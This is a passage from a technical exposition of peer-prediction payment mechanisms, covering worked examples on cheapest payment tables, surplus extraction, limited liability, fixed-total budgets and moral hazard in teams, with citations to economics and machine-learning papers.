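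Redistribution reverses the effect of other people's laziness. Suppose the payer gives each of the ten agents a fee of 9 and sets the penalty so that eight points is the best size. A compliant agent then gains 8 on average if the other nine use four points, because they pay larger penalties than it does. If they use sixteen, it loses 4. The formulas give the following average payoffs for an agent that uses eight points, before any margin:

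| What the others do | Original rule | Observed number of participants | Correction for noise | Redistributed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine use 8 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine use 4 points | −0.89 | −0.89 | 0 | 8 |
| Nine use 16 points | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | −4 |
| Four use 8 points, five stay out | −1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One uses 8 points, eight stay out | −7.11 | 0 | Not available | No incentive to work |

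If a lone participant receives nothing, nobody taking part is still an equilibrium under each of these repairs. Paying a lone participant a flat fee does not help much, because that agent would use only one point. The reference would then be so noisy that, under the rule with the observed number of participants, a second agent that joined with eight points would expect to lose 56. It would therefore be an equilibrium for one agent to send a one-point average and everyone else to stay out.

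*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) describes two workers who each receive a bonus if a joint project succeeds, which requires both to complete their tasks. A worker who works always completes his task, and one who shirks completes it with probability p. If p is one half and working costs 1, a bonus of 2 makes working worthwhile when the other worker works, but it takes 4 when the other shirks. Setting both bonuses slightly above 2 therefore leaves an equilibrium in which both shirk. To rule that out when the offers are public, the firm has to offer one worker slightly more than 4, so that he works whatever the other does. The other can then rely on him and will work for slightly more than 2. This raises the total bonuses from about 4 to about 6.

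In the ten-agent case, a payer with access to the data source can take the place of the reliable worker. It averages eight points itself and compares every agent only with that average. An agent's expected pay then no longer depends on the other agents, so with a small margin, its best choice is to join and use eight points whatever the others do, even if nobody else joins. If data cost the payer as much as they cost an agent, its own sample adds 9 per round to its spending. With a margin of 0.10 per agent, the payer spends 100 in total instead of 90. Individual payments also become as variable as they are when each agent is compared with a single peer.

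## Payment for matching answers at exactly the cost of the work

Many tasks call for a label instead of a number. In the main example of *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, two agents look at the same picture, which is equally likely to show a cat or a tiger. Looking costs an agent 0.1 and gives the right label 90% of the time. The payer never learns the true label and can only compare the two agents' labels. It can still get honest work from both agents by paying each an average of 0.1, but each agent's incentive to work now depends on whether its peer works too.

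### The cheapest payments that get honest work

A payment rule for labels is a table, R, with one amount of money for each pair of labels that an agent and its peer might report. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* finds the cheapest table with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the entries in the table, and the sum to minimize is an honest agent's expected payment. Suppose that the peer looks and reports honestly, and write c for the cost of looking. The table then has to satisfy three constraints:

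- An agent that looks and reports what it saw expects at least c, whichever label it saw.
- An agent that looks and reports a different label expects at most c.
- An agent that reports without looking expects at most zero.

Because of the first constraint, no table can cost less than c on average. By the theorem, the payer can bring the average cost down to exactly c if the agent has some chance of seeing each label and the *belief matrix*, B, is invertible. B has a row for each label the agent might see, listing the probabilities that the peer saw each label in that case. In the picture example, the two agents see the same animal if both are right (probability 0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so the rows are (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82).

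The proof chooses the expected payments first, then finds a payment table R that produces them. Let M list what an agent expects to receive for each combination of a label seen (the row) and a label reported (the column). Then M = BRᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If B is invertible, such an R exists for every M, so the payer can set the expected payment to c for every honest report and to −cγ/(1 − γ) for every false one, where γ is the probability of the label the agent sees most often. If an agent guesses, its report matches the label it would have seen with probability at most γ, so it expects at most γc − (1 − γ) × cγ/(1 − γ) = 0.

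With cats and tigers, γ is one half, so an honest report is worth 0.1 on average and a false one −0.1. Solving for R gives a payment of 5/32, or about 0.156, when the labels match and a fine of the same size when they don't. An honest agent that looked expects to earn (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1.

The method also works where equal rewards for every match would fail, as in Miller and colleagues' example of buyers who hide a bad experience. If forming an opinion costs 1, the construction in the proof pays a buyer who reports "good" 5.69 for a match and fines them 10.56 for a mismatch. For a report of "bad", the reward is 9.71 and the fine is 6.54. The larger reward and smaller fine for "bad" make up for the lower chance of a match, so an honest buyer expects a net payment of exactly 1 after either experience.

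### When the belief matrix is invertible

A matrix is invertible if no row is a combination of the other rows. With two labels, this means that an agent has different expectations about its peer after seeing a cat than after seeing a tiger.

With three labels, the condition can fail even though each label leads to a different belief. Suppose the payer adds the label "unclear", and an agent that finds the picture unclear has beliefs exactly halfway between those of an agent that saw a cat and one that saw a tiger. Whatever the payer offers for the report "unclear", the first agent's expected payment from it is the average of what the other two would expect from the same report. The first constraint requires this average to be at least c, and the second requires that neither of the other two expect more than c, so all three must expect exactly c. But then an agent that never looked also expects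 c from reporting "unclear", which violates the third constraint, so no table of payments solves the program.

Such exact coincidences are rare, and *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* notes that the theorem's conditions hold for "almost all" beliefs. Near misses are more of a problem in practice, because the theorem limits only the average payment, so individual rewards and fines can be very large. If both agents in the picture example have accuracy p, the reward and the fine must each be c/(4(p − ½)²). For work that costs 0.1, that is 0.156 at 90% accuracy, 2.50 at 60% and 250 at 51%, although the average payment is 0.1 in each case.

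### The same idea in auctions

The theorem has its roots in auction theory. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, considered bidders who know something about one another that the seller does not. They identified exactly when a seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Economists call this *full surplus extraction*, because the bidders keep none of the gains from trade. To achieve it, the seller must be able to construct suitable lotteries.

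Suppose an object is worth either 10 or 20 to a buyer, and a second person, who reports their own value honestly, has the same value as the buyer with probability 0.82. The seller offers two contracts. The first has a fixed price of 20. The second has a price of 10 plus a side bet, in which the buyer pays another 16.40 if the second person's value is high and gets back 3.60 if it is low. For a low-value buyer, the bet costs 0.18 × 16.40 − 0.82 × 3.60 = 0 on average. For a high-value buyer, it costs 12.80 on average, which is more than the 10 saved on the price. The high-value buyer therefore chooses the first contract and the low-value buyer chooses the second, and each pays, on average, exactly what the object is worth to them.

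Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019) set out the general argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*. If no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, then for each type there is a bet that, on average, costs that type nothing and costs every other type something. The seller can make the bet as large as necessary, because its size doesn't affect the average payment of the type it is meant for. Almost all beliefs meet the condition when there are at least as many outcomes to bet on as types.

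In the labelling problem, the label an agent saw plays the role of the buyer's value, and the peer's report is the outcome to bet on. Invertibility is slightly stronger than Cremer and McLean's condition, because it also excludes combinations with negative weights, but their condition is enough for the linear program too. For each label, the payer can offer c plus a side bet that breaks even on average for an agent that saw that label and loses on average for an agent that saw any other. An agent that hasn't looked doesn't know which label it would have seen, so it expects to lose the bet on average, and a large enough bet brings its expected payment below zero.

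Bidders in Cremer and McLean's auction already have their information, but a labeller has to work for it. *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara, 2003) extends the theorem to agents that first choose an action nobody can observe. It requires that an agent's belief after taking the requested action and seeing a given label not be a weighted average of the beliefs it could have had after seeing another label or taking a different action. This condition holds when the different action is guessing, because a guesser's belief is (0.5, 0.5), and no weighted average of that and (0.18, 0.82), the belief after working and seeing the other label, equals (0.82, 0.18).

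Spying on the peer fails the test, because an agent that has seen the peer's answer has the belief (1, 0) or (0, 1), and (0.82, 0.18) is an average of those two. In Obara's auction example, bidders can pay either to study the object or to steal the other bidder's information. When the stakes are high, the side bets have to be large, which makes stealing more attractive. Full extraction can therefore fail, and Obara offers this as one reason why real sellers don't use such elaborate schemes. The seller can still get arbitrarily close to full extraction for almost all information structures if agents choose their actions partly at random and report both their action and what they learned.

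### Making guessing unprofitable

At 5/32, an agent that looks and reports honestly receives 0.1 on average and spends 0.1, so it breaks even. A guesser also breaks even, because it receives nothing on average and spends nothing. Looking, guessing and staying out are therefore all best responses. The distance rule gives a stronger incentive, because an agent that takes part with fewer points than requested loses money. At 5/32, the payer can't make looking better than guessing by adding a small bonus for taking part, since guessers would collect it too.

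The payer can strengthen the incentive by making the side bet larger. Let match be 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't, and pay

0.1 + t × (match − 0.82)

When both agents work, match averages 0.82, so the expected payment is 0.1 for every t, and the budget stays balanced in expectation however steep the rule is. A guesser matches half the time and expects 0.1 − 0.32t, which is negative once t exceeds 0.3125. At t = 0.3125, the payments are the original plus and minus 5/32. An agent that looks and then reports the wrong animal matches with probability 0.18, so it expects to lose 0.64t once the cost of looking is included.

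At t = 1, for example, the agent receives 0.28 for a match and pays 0.72 for a mismatch. A guesser now loses 0.22 on average, so the payer can add a bonus of 0.05 to make working profitable while guessing still loses money. But an honest agent still pays the fine 18% of the time, and the standard deviation of its pay rises from 0.12 to 0.38. The payer must also be able to collect fines and know in advance that an honest agent's answer matches with probability 0.82.

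A steeper rule also rewards spying more. An agent that copies its peer always matches and receives 0.1 + 0.18t. If spying costs the same as looking, the agent earns a profit of 0.18t, so the payer can't deter spying by raising t.

### Doubt about the peer's effort

All of this assumes that the peer works. Suppose instead that the peer works with probability w and otherwise guesses at random. An agent that works then matches with probability 0.82w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.32w. After the cost of looking, its expected payoff is

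−0.32t × (1 − w)

which is negative for every w below 1. A guesser matches half the time whatever the peer does, so its payoff is still 0.1 − 0.32t. Working therefore beats guessing only if w > 0.3125/t. These formulas give the following figures:

| t | Payment for a match | Payment for a mismatch | Guesser's payoff | Worker's payoff, w = 0.9 | Worker's payoff, w = 0.5 | Working beats guessing if |
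|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 | w > 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.16 | w > 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −4.00 | −1.50 | −0.16 | −0.80 | w > 0.06 |

At t = 5/32, any doubt that the peer will work makes guessing better than working. With a larger t, working can still be better despite some doubt, but a worker also loses more when the peer turns out to be idle. At t = 5, an agent that thinks its peer works nine times out of ten expects to lose more than the work costs, so it would rather stay out.

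A bonus for taking part can cover this loss, but it has to be smaller than a guesser's expected loss. At t = 1, an agent that expects its peer to work 80% of the time needs a bonus of at least 0.064, and any bonus below 0.22 keeps guessing unprofitable. With this bonus, the payer spends at least 64% more than the work costs. At t = 0.5, the agent needs a bonus of only 0.032, but the bonus must stay below 0.06.

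Under the distance rule, idle peers lower an agent's pay by the same amount however much the agent works. For labels, an agent with accuracy p and a peer with accuracy q match with probability

½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

The two accuracies multiply, so an agent's own accuracy is worth less when the peer is less accurate, and worth nothing when the peer guesses.

The difference comes from the agents' errors, not from how the payer measures distance. If the payer codes a cat as 0 and a tiger as 1, the squared distance between two labels is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so paying for matches is the same as deducting money for squared distance. With averages of data points, the product of two agents' errors averages to zero. With labels, an error on a tiger is always too low and an error on a cat is always too high, so when two labellers are both wrong, their errors have the same sign. The product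 of their errors then averages (1 − p)(1 − q), which depends on both agents' effort, so the effect of one agent's effort depends on the other's effort.

*Learning to Incentivize* builds this dependence into a model where workers have different costs. Each worker knows its own cost and the distribution of the others' costs, and earns a bonus, B, for matching a random peer. Workers are right with probability P_H if they make an effort and P_L if they don't. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone whose cost is below some cutoff c\* works, and an interior cutoff satisfies

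c\* = B(P_H − P_L) × [2P_L − 1 + 2(P_H − P_L)F(c\*)]

where F(c\*) is the share of workers with costs below the cutoff. The right-hand side is what working adds to a worker's expected bonus, and it grows with the share of peers who work. If idle workers are right only half the time, the bracket is zero when nobody works, so universal idleness is an equilibrium at any bonus. If they do even slightly better than chance, there is only one symmetric cutoff, and some workers always make an effort.

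In the picture example, suppose a free glance gives the right label 60% of the time. Looking properly then raises the chance of a match by 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 even if the peer only glances. With t above 1.67, the extra pay exceeds the cost of 0.1, so an agent that takes part does best to work properly whether its peer works or glances. When a careless answer still carries some information, the payer can therefore recover some of the distance rule's independence.

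Comparing an agent's label with the majority label of its peers also strengthens the incentive to work. If nine peers all work, their majority label is almost always right, and working raises the agent's chance of matching it by 0.40, against 0.32 with a single peer. If each peer works only half the time and otherwise guesses, the gain is 0.32 with the majority and 0.16 with a single peer. *Learning to Incentivize* proves that, with enough workers, comparing with the majority gets the same effort with a smaller bonus and a lower total payment. Under the distance rule, averaging over more peers made pay less variable but did not change the incentive.

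A majority can also include a bloc of idle agents. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) studies a rule that splits a reward among the majority and a penalty among the minority. Idle agents all report the label that seemed more likely beforehand. If they collect more of the reward on average than workers do, raising the reward relative to the penalty favors idleness, yet workers may need a high reward to cover their costs. With ten agents, four of them idle, and workers who were wrong 10% of the time, adjusting the ratio of reward to penalty could repair a failing rule. With eleven agents, five of them idle, and workers who were wrong 45% of the time, no ratio both covered workers' costs and discouraged idleness.

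### The option to pass

Doubt about whether peers will work matters less if idle agents have a reason to leave. Suppose an agent can pass, for no pay and at no cost, and the payer uses the rule above with t = 1 and a bonus of 0.05. A random guess matches an independent peer's answer half the time, whatever the peer does, so a guesser loses 0.17 on average and would do better to pass. An agent that realizes this can expect the peers who don't pass to have worked. It then earns a profit of 0.05 by working, provided at least one peer takes part. This argument holds only if agents trust one another's reasoning, and it doesn't rule out agents that all send the same label without looking.

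In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) used this kind of self-selection to screen agents by ability. Each agent compares two objects and says which ranks higher. An agent's *quality* is its probability of finding the correct ranking when it makes an effort. The payer rewards agreement with another agent and charges for disagreement. Witkowski and colleagues show that the payer can set these amounts so that agents above any chosen quality take part and work, while those below it stay out.

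The picture example shows how the screening works. Suppose the labellers' accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the payer wants only those above 80%. If only they take part, their average accuracy is 90%, and a labeller at the 80% cutoff matches with probability ½ + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.74. The payer therefore offers 0.1 + t × (match − 0.74). At t = 0.5, this means 0.23 for a match and a fine of 0.27 for a mismatch, with the following results when the other participants are above the cutoff and work:

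| Choice | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | 0 |
| Guess | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Work with 60% accuracy | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Work with 80% accuracy | 0.74 | 0 |
| Work with 90% accuracy | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Work with 100% accuracy | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Guessers and poor labellers decline to take part, so the average participant is 90% accurate, as the calculation assumed. The payer needs to know how accuracy varies across the labellers, but not which of them are accurate.

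Better labellers earn more than their costs, so the payer no longer pays each participant exactly the cost of the work. The lowest t that keeps guessing from being profitable is 0.1/0.24, or about 0.42, and the average payment is then 0.133 per participant, a third above the cost. Even a payer with a perfect test of who is above 80% would have to spend this much if it paid everyone for matches under the same rule. For a labeller at the cutoff, working would still have to be at least as good as both guessing and staying out, and those two conditions determine the payments. Witkowski and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, where self-selection has the same expected cost as the cheapest rule a payer with such a test could use.

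## What a balanced budget can mean

The rules so far balance the budget only on average, but some payers face tighter limits. An employer may refuse to pay anyone more than the work cost, a platform may be unable to collect fines, and a payer with a fixed grant may have to spend the same total whatever the agents report.

The table applies each requirement to the picture example, in which looking costs 0.1, an agent who looks matches a working peer 82% of the time, and one who guesses matches half the time.

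| Requirement | Does the cooperative equilibrium survive? | Average payment per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay equals the cost | Yes | 0.1 |
| No payment exceeds the cost | No, because looking and guessing can lead to the same outcomes | – |
| No payment is negative | Yes, but the payer spends more than the cost | 0.256 |
| Total payments are the same in every outcome | Yes, with at least three agents | 0.1 |
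| No payment is negative and the total is fixed | Yes, with at least three agents | 0.313 |

### A cap on every payment

Suppose the payer may never pay an agent more than c, the cost of the work. An agent who works must expect to be paid at least c, or it would stay out. A payment that never exceeds c can average c only if it always equals c. The payer must therefore pay exactly c in every outcome that can occur when everyone works, and can pay less only in other outcomes.

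An agent who works is paid c in every outcome that work can produce. If shirking leads only to those same outcomes, an agent who shirks is also always paid c, and keeps what it saved by not working. A cooperative equilibrium therefore needs some outcome that only shirking can produce. If shirking saves the agent k and produces such an outcome with probability π, the payer can deter shirking by paying c − k/π or less in that outcome.

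In the picture example, honest labels disagree 18% of the time, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone guessed, and the cap turns the rule into a flat fee. If looking always gave the right label, a mismatch with a working peer could come only from guessing. The payer could then pay 0.1 for a match and charge 0.1 for a mismatch. Without fines, even perfect accuracy would not be enough, because a guesser would still collect 0.1 half the time.

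Averages of data points rarely reveal shirking either. With Gaussian noise, the average of eight points can take any value that a single point can. Yes-or-no data reveal slightly more. The average of eight answers, coded as 1 and 0, is always a multiple of 1/8, so an agent who reports 1/3 can't have used eight. This would catch some agents who use three, five, six or seven answers, but none who use one, two or four.

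The payer can come close to the cap by threatening enormous fines. Suppose the ten agents report single numbers with Gaussian noise, and the payer gives each agent 9.60 but fines it if its report lies more than 2σ from the mean of the others. The fine has to be about 7.4 million for eight points to be the best response. An agent who uses eight points incurs the fine about once in 12 million rounds, which costs it 0.60 per round on average.

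### The price of limited liability

Under limited liability, the payer can't collect fines, so an agent who shirks can lose at most its reward. Let the payer offer r for a match and r′ for a mismatch, both at least zero. An agent matches with probability q₁ if it works and q₀ if it guesses. Working is a best response if

q₁r + (1 − q₁)r′ − c ≥ q₀r + (1 − q₀)r′

which means that r − r′ must be at least c/(q₁ − q₀). The expected payment to a working agent is r′ + q₁(r − r′). This is smallest when the payer offers nothing for a mismatch, so expected pay is at least

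c × q₁/(q₁ − q₀)

In the picture example, this comes to 0.1 × 0.82/0.32, or about 0.256. The payer offers 0.3125 for a match and nothing for a mismatch, which leaves a working agent a surplus of 5/32, or about 0.156. A guesser earns the same amount on average, because it collects 0.3125 half the time. The agent can always guess, so the payer has to make working at least as attractive.

The cheapest table with fines paid 5/32 for a match and charged 5/32 for a mismatch. Limited liability adds 5/32 to both payments, so the surplus equals the fine that the payer can no longer collect. That fine grows quickly as accuracy falls, so low accuracy now raises the average payment as well as the individual payments.

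The payer can reduce the surplus by judging several tasks together. Suppose each agent labels ten pictures, at a total cost of 1. Rewarding each match separately leaves a surplus of 1.56. Paying a single bonus of 1.47 for at least eight matches reduces it to 0.08. An agent who looks at every picture earns this bonus 74% of the time, and one who guesses throughout earns it 5% of the time. A bonus of 7.33 for matching on all ten pictures would reduce the surplus to 0.007, but an agent who looks at every picture would earn that bonus only about one time in seven.

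Limited liability can even add nothing to the payer's cost when shirkers have costs of their own. In the ten-agent case, suppose an agent who takes part must buy at least one data point, for 2, and reports what it computed. Suppose also that each report has ten entries with independent Gaussian errors of equal size. The payer can offer 11.84 if the squared distance from the others' mean is below 0.177σ², and nothing otherwise. When everyone uses eight points, an agent earns this bonus 76% of the time, so its average payment is 9, which equals the cost of the work. Eight is also its best positive number of points. With single-number reports, any distance-based rule without negative payments costs at least 17.78 per agent, nearly twice the cost of the work.

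### The budget measurements of 2025

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* measured how much payers can save with such bonuses. In its simulation, 50 agents labelled 500 chemical compounds as suitable or unsuitable for synthesis. Each agent labelled 50 compounds, so every compound received five labels. The error rates came from a real dataset, in which labellers correctly labelled 90.5% of compounds of the more common kind and 71.7% of the others. An agent's effort, e, is the probability that it examines a compound instead of guessing, and effort costs the agent e².

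The researchers chose four target levels of effort and calculated the budget that would make each level an equilibrium. They compared linear pay, which rises steadily with the score, to a fixed bonus for every agent who scored above the 75th percentile. In both cases, payments could not be negative and had to cover the agents' costs on average.

The advantage of the bonus grew as the target rose, because scores distinguish effort from luck more clearly when agents work harder. Scoring rules that respond strongly to effort, relative to their random variation, needed smaller budgets. The paper's own rule, *enforced agreement*, performed best. It fixes in advance how many times each label may appear in an agent's answers, flips randomly chosen answers to reach those numbers, and then counts matches with a peer. Agents therefore can't gain by reporting the more common label too often.

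The error rates also make it possible to estimate the amounts for the simplest score, the share of an agent's labels that match a peer's. The following figures are a calculation, not the paper's results. They treat matches as independent and scores as approximately normal:

| Target effort | Cost per agent | Average linear pay | Average pay from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.54 | 0.59 |
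| 0.8 | 0.64 | 7.32 | 0.57 |

Linear pay is expensive because the payer also rewards guessers, who match 55% of the time. Few guessers reach the cutoff for the bonus.

At the higher target, the bonus averages less than the cost of the work, so agents would stay out. A base payment of 0.07 would cover the gap, but an agent who guessed every label would collect it too and would occasionally win the bonus. That agent would earn 0.095 on average, while an agent who worked as requested would only break even. The simulation's equilibrium condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only small changes in effort. With a lower cutoff, which about 35% of agents pass, and a bonus of 1.96, agents no longer earn more by guessing than by working, and average pay is 0.68.

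### Fixing the total

With three or more agents, the payer can spend the same total in every outcome without weakening the incentive to work. Arrange the n agents in a circle, and let match(i, i+1) be 1 if agent i's label agrees with the next agent's and 0 if it doesn't. Agent i receives

c + t × [match(i, i+1) − match(i+1, i+2)]

Each match adds t to one agent's pay and subtracts t from the previous agent's, so these amounts cancel and the payer pays nc in total.

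Agent i can affect only its own match with agent i+1, because the subtracted match compares two other agents. If everyone works, both matches average 0.82 and agent i expects c. If agent i guesses, it expects 0.1 − 0.32t, the same as when the payer subtracted a fixed 0.82. The payer no longer has to know the 0.82 in advance, because the match between the other two agents provides an estimate of it.

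At t = 1, payments to three agents always total 0.30. Each agent receives 0.10 in 82% of rounds, receives 1.10 in 9%, and owes 0.90 in the remaining 9%. The method fails with only two agents because agent i+2 is agent i, so both terms refer to the same match and cancel, and each agent always receives 0.10.

The same circle works with distances. In the ten-agent case, the payer can give agent i

9 − (64/σ²) × [‖gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁‖² − ‖gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ₊₂‖²]

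If the others use eight points each, agent i expects to be paid 17 − 64/s for using s points. This is the same as under Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu's rule, but the payer now spends 90 in every round.

This is a special case of a technique that Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) developed in *Collective Revelation* for paying experts for forecasts. Subtracting the group's average score from each agent's score is a simpler way to balance a budget, but it can weaken the incentive when agents are scored against one another, because an agent's report also affects its peers' scores. In a circle of three labellers, looking at the picture raises an agent's own score and that of the agent before it by the same amount, so subtracting the average would leave only a third of the incentive.

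Goel and colleagues therefore score each agent i within a group of k neighbors and subtract the average score of the next k − 1 agents, each scored in its own group. Agent i belongs to none of those groups if k < n/2 + 1. If the cooperative choices are an equilibrium in every group of k, they remain one in the full game. Total payments equal a constant C whatever the agents do. The circle above has k = 2, so it needs at least three agents. Goel and colleagues' own rule for yes-or-no events needs groups of at least three, which raises the minimum to five agents, though they describe a separate method for four. They treat C as an optional subsidy because their experts already have their information. Agents who must first do costly work will take part only if C is at least nc.

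*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar subtraction to deter clients from exaggerating their gradients to pull a shared model towards their own data. In each round, a client pays in proportion to the squared length of its gradient minus the average squared length of the others', so the payments sum to zero. If all clients had data from the same source, the true gradient would cancel and the expected charge would depend only on noise, so this rule could also reward honest clients for using more data. A client could reduce its charge without doing any work by sending a shorter gradient, but the model assumes that clients can only lengthen their gradients or add noise.

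The disadvantage of a fixed total is that the payer spends it even if nobody works. If all the labellers guess, every match averages one half, so each labeller expects 0.1 without doing any work. Under the rule that subtracts a fixed 0.82, the same labellers would pass at t = 1.

Combining a fixed total with limited liability also costs the payer more than limited liability alone. An agent in the circle can lose t, so the guaranteed part of its pay must be at least t. The smallest t that makes working as good as guessing is 0.3125, so the payer spends 0.3125 per agent, compared with 0.256 when the total can vary.

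### Teams that share only their output

A well-known theorem seems to suggest that a group can't balance its budget and work efficiently at the same time. The theorem, from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1981), is about groups whose members choose their own effort but can observe only what the group produces. Effort is *efficient* when it maximizes the value of the output minus everyone's costs of effort. Efficient effort is not a Nash equilibrium if the members always divide the whole output among themselves and each share depends only on the total.

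Suppose ten partners each choose an effort a, which adds a to the output and costs the partner a²/2. The efficient effort is 1, which gives an output of 10 and a surplus of 5 after costs. If the partners split the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what they add, so each chooses an effort of 0.1 and the surplus is 0.95.

Unequal or more complicated shares don't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) begins with a calculus argument for smooth sharing rules. For efficient effort to be a best response, each partner's share would have to rise by a full unit when output rises by one unit, but all the shares together can rise by only one unit. Border points out that a team might instead choose a rule with jumps, which this argument doesn't cover.

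His full proof covers those too. Suppose output in the example is 0.1 below the efficient level. Any one of the ten partners could have caused this by reducing its effort from 1 to 0.9, saving itself 0.095. Nobody knows who did it, so to deter all ten, each share must fall by at least 0.095, or 0.95 in total. But the partners have only 0.1 less to divide, so the shares can't all fall by enough.

The team can solve the problem by giving some of the money to an outsider. Suppose each partner receives 0.60 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who works earns 0.10 after costs. If one partner shirks while the others work, everyone loses the bonus, so each partner does better by working when the others do. The outsider keeps 4 when the team succeeds and the whole output when it fails. Holmstrom concludes that a principal has an important role in running schemes that don't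 balance the budget, and that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the team an advantage over partnerships.

A payer who compares reports can get around the theorem in two ways. The payer can use outside money, as when it charges two labellers for a mismatch and keeps the fines. It can also use the agents' separate reports. In the circle, the pattern of matches depends on who guessed, so the payer can take money from one agent and give it to another. The rule in Holmstrom's team has to punish everyone because output falls by the same amount whoever shirks.

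The payer doesn't necessarily need a separate signal about every agent. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that for n agents whose joint output has m measurable dimensions, exact budget balance, limited liability and efficiency are almost always compatible if the total number of effort dimensions, divided by n − 1, is less than m, and otherwise are not. For ten agents who each choose one kind of effort, the ratio is 10/9, so one measure of output is too few, as Holmstrom found, but two are enough. With two such agents the ratio is 2, so three measures are needed.

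Risk aversion can also make efficient effort possible under a balanced budget. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, analyzes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when output is low. To balance the budget, the penalties go to the member who is spared. If that member is chosen at random, a shirker faces a gamble with a small chance of a large prize, and a sufficiently risk-averse member will work to avoid it. Rasmusen shows that this contract achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other that balances the budget.

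### Finding someone who is innocent

With two labellers, no table of payments with a fixed total can induce both to work honestly. If one agent guesses at random while the other works, all four pairs of labels are equally likely, whichever agent guesses. To deter guessing, each agent's average payment must be at least 0.1 lower in this case than when both work. The average total would then have to be at least 0.2 lower, which is impossible if the total is fixed.

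A third labeller breaks the symmetry. If agent 1 guesses while agents 2 and 3 work, it matches each of them only 50% of the time, but they still match each other 82% of the time. Neither agent 2 nor agent 3 could have caused this pattern alone, so the payer can safely give them what agent 1 loses. In the circle, agent 2 receives all of it on average.

*Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) turns this into a general condition. A partnership can provide incentives only if it can *attribute* every profitable deviation, meaning that for each one, some behavior by the group produces statistics that rule out at least one person as the deviator. A mediator can have the group behave in different ways and use each to attribute different deviations, which allows partnerships to provide incentives that would otherwise be impossible. In the earlier *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*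 (Obara and Rahman, 2006), a team comes close to efficiency by giving its members different information and appointing one of them as a "secret principal".

Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, found the corresponding conditions for agents who already have private information and only have to report it. They require exact budget balance and also that every agent be willing to take part after learning its information. Two conditions together guarantee that a payment rule can achieve this for any plan with a nonnegative expected surplus:

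- Cremer and McLean's condition on agents' beliefs allows the rule to punish lies on average.
- *Identifiability* says that if the reports follow any pattern other than the honest one, at least one agent has made a report that could not have produced that pattern through its own lying. The rule can then give the fines to that agent.

If either condition fails, some set of preferences makes efficient decisions impossible under these requirements. Identifiability fails for two agents with equally many possible pieces of information. With three or more agents, it almost always holds if no agent has more possible pieces of information than there are combinations of the others' information. The exception is three agents with two possible pieces of information each, though Kosenok and Severinov calculate that even then 88% of probability distributions drawn at random are identifiable. The picture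 example with three labellers is such a case, and it satisfies identifiability.

A seemingly easier solution, in which agents form groups and each group's fines go to an agent outside it, can fail. Kosenok and Severinov point out that the outsider's information may affect how much it expects to receive, so it may refuse to take part. For instance, in Miller and colleagues' product ratings, a buyer with a good experience expects two other buyers to agree 66% of the time, and one with a bad experience expects 56%. If the payer subtracts that agreement from the buyer's pay, the deduction the buyer expects depends on what the buyer saw. This doesn't matter for labellers who commit to the task before they look, because only the average over both experiences affects their decision to join.

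### Keeping agents unsure which rule applies

In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) balances the budget by announcing several payment rules and choosing one after the agents report. The choice must not depend on the reports. Each rule balances the budget exactly, but different rules are bad for different agents. If agents judge uncertainty by the worst case, each considers only the rule that is worst for it.

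Odahara's example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner pays 6, which the auctioneer would normally keep. Rule A instead gives 3 to each losing bidder, while rule B returns all 6 to the winner. The winner's worst case is rule A, where it pays 6, and the losers' worst case is rule B, where they receive nothing. Each bidder's worst case is therefore the same as its outcome in the original auction, although the auctioneer keeps nothing under either rule. The same formulas apply to every set of bids, so bidders keep their original incentives to bid honestly.

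If the agents know exactly how often each rule applies, this method can repair only rules that already balance. With a little uncertainty, it can repair any rule that never pays out more than it takes in, but the individual payments must grow as the uncertainty shrinks. Odahara suggests using the method for occasional settlements, because agents who face the same scheme repeatedly may learn these frequencies.

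The same idea could fix the total for two labellers, which is impossible with an ordinary table. Each agent still receives 5/32 for a match and pays a fine of 5/32 for a mismatch, and the total is set at 0.3125, the amount the two receive together when they match. After a mismatch, the fines bring the money the payer has left to 0.625. Rule A gives this to the first agent and rule B gives it to the second. An agent that considers only the worst case ignores the extra money and is as willing to look at the picture as before. But an agent that thinks the two rules are equally likely expects 5/32 from either a match or a mismatch, so it has no reason to look.

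## Agreement without work, and false reports

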